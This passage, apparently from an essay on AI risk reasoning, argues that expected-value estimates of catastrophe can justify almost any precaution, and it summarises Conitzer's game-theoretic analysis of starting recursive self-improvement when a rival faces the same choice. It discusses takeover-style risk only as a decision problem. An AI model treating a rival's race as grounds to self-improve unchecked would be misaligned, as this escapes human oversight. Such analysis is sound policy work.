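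This kind of calculation can justify almost anything if people apply it mechanically. Even an invented risk of 0.01% would make the same precaution worth 80,000 lives. Precautions can also create new dangers, for example if a government concentrates AI in one project to keep it safe. Decision-makers therefore need to know how each option would change the risk, which is different from knowing how large the risk is. Conitzer's paper analyses one such choice, whether to start recursive self-improvement when a rival faces the same decision. If the rival will go ahead regardless, holding back may reduce the danger much less than someone's overall p(doom) suggests.
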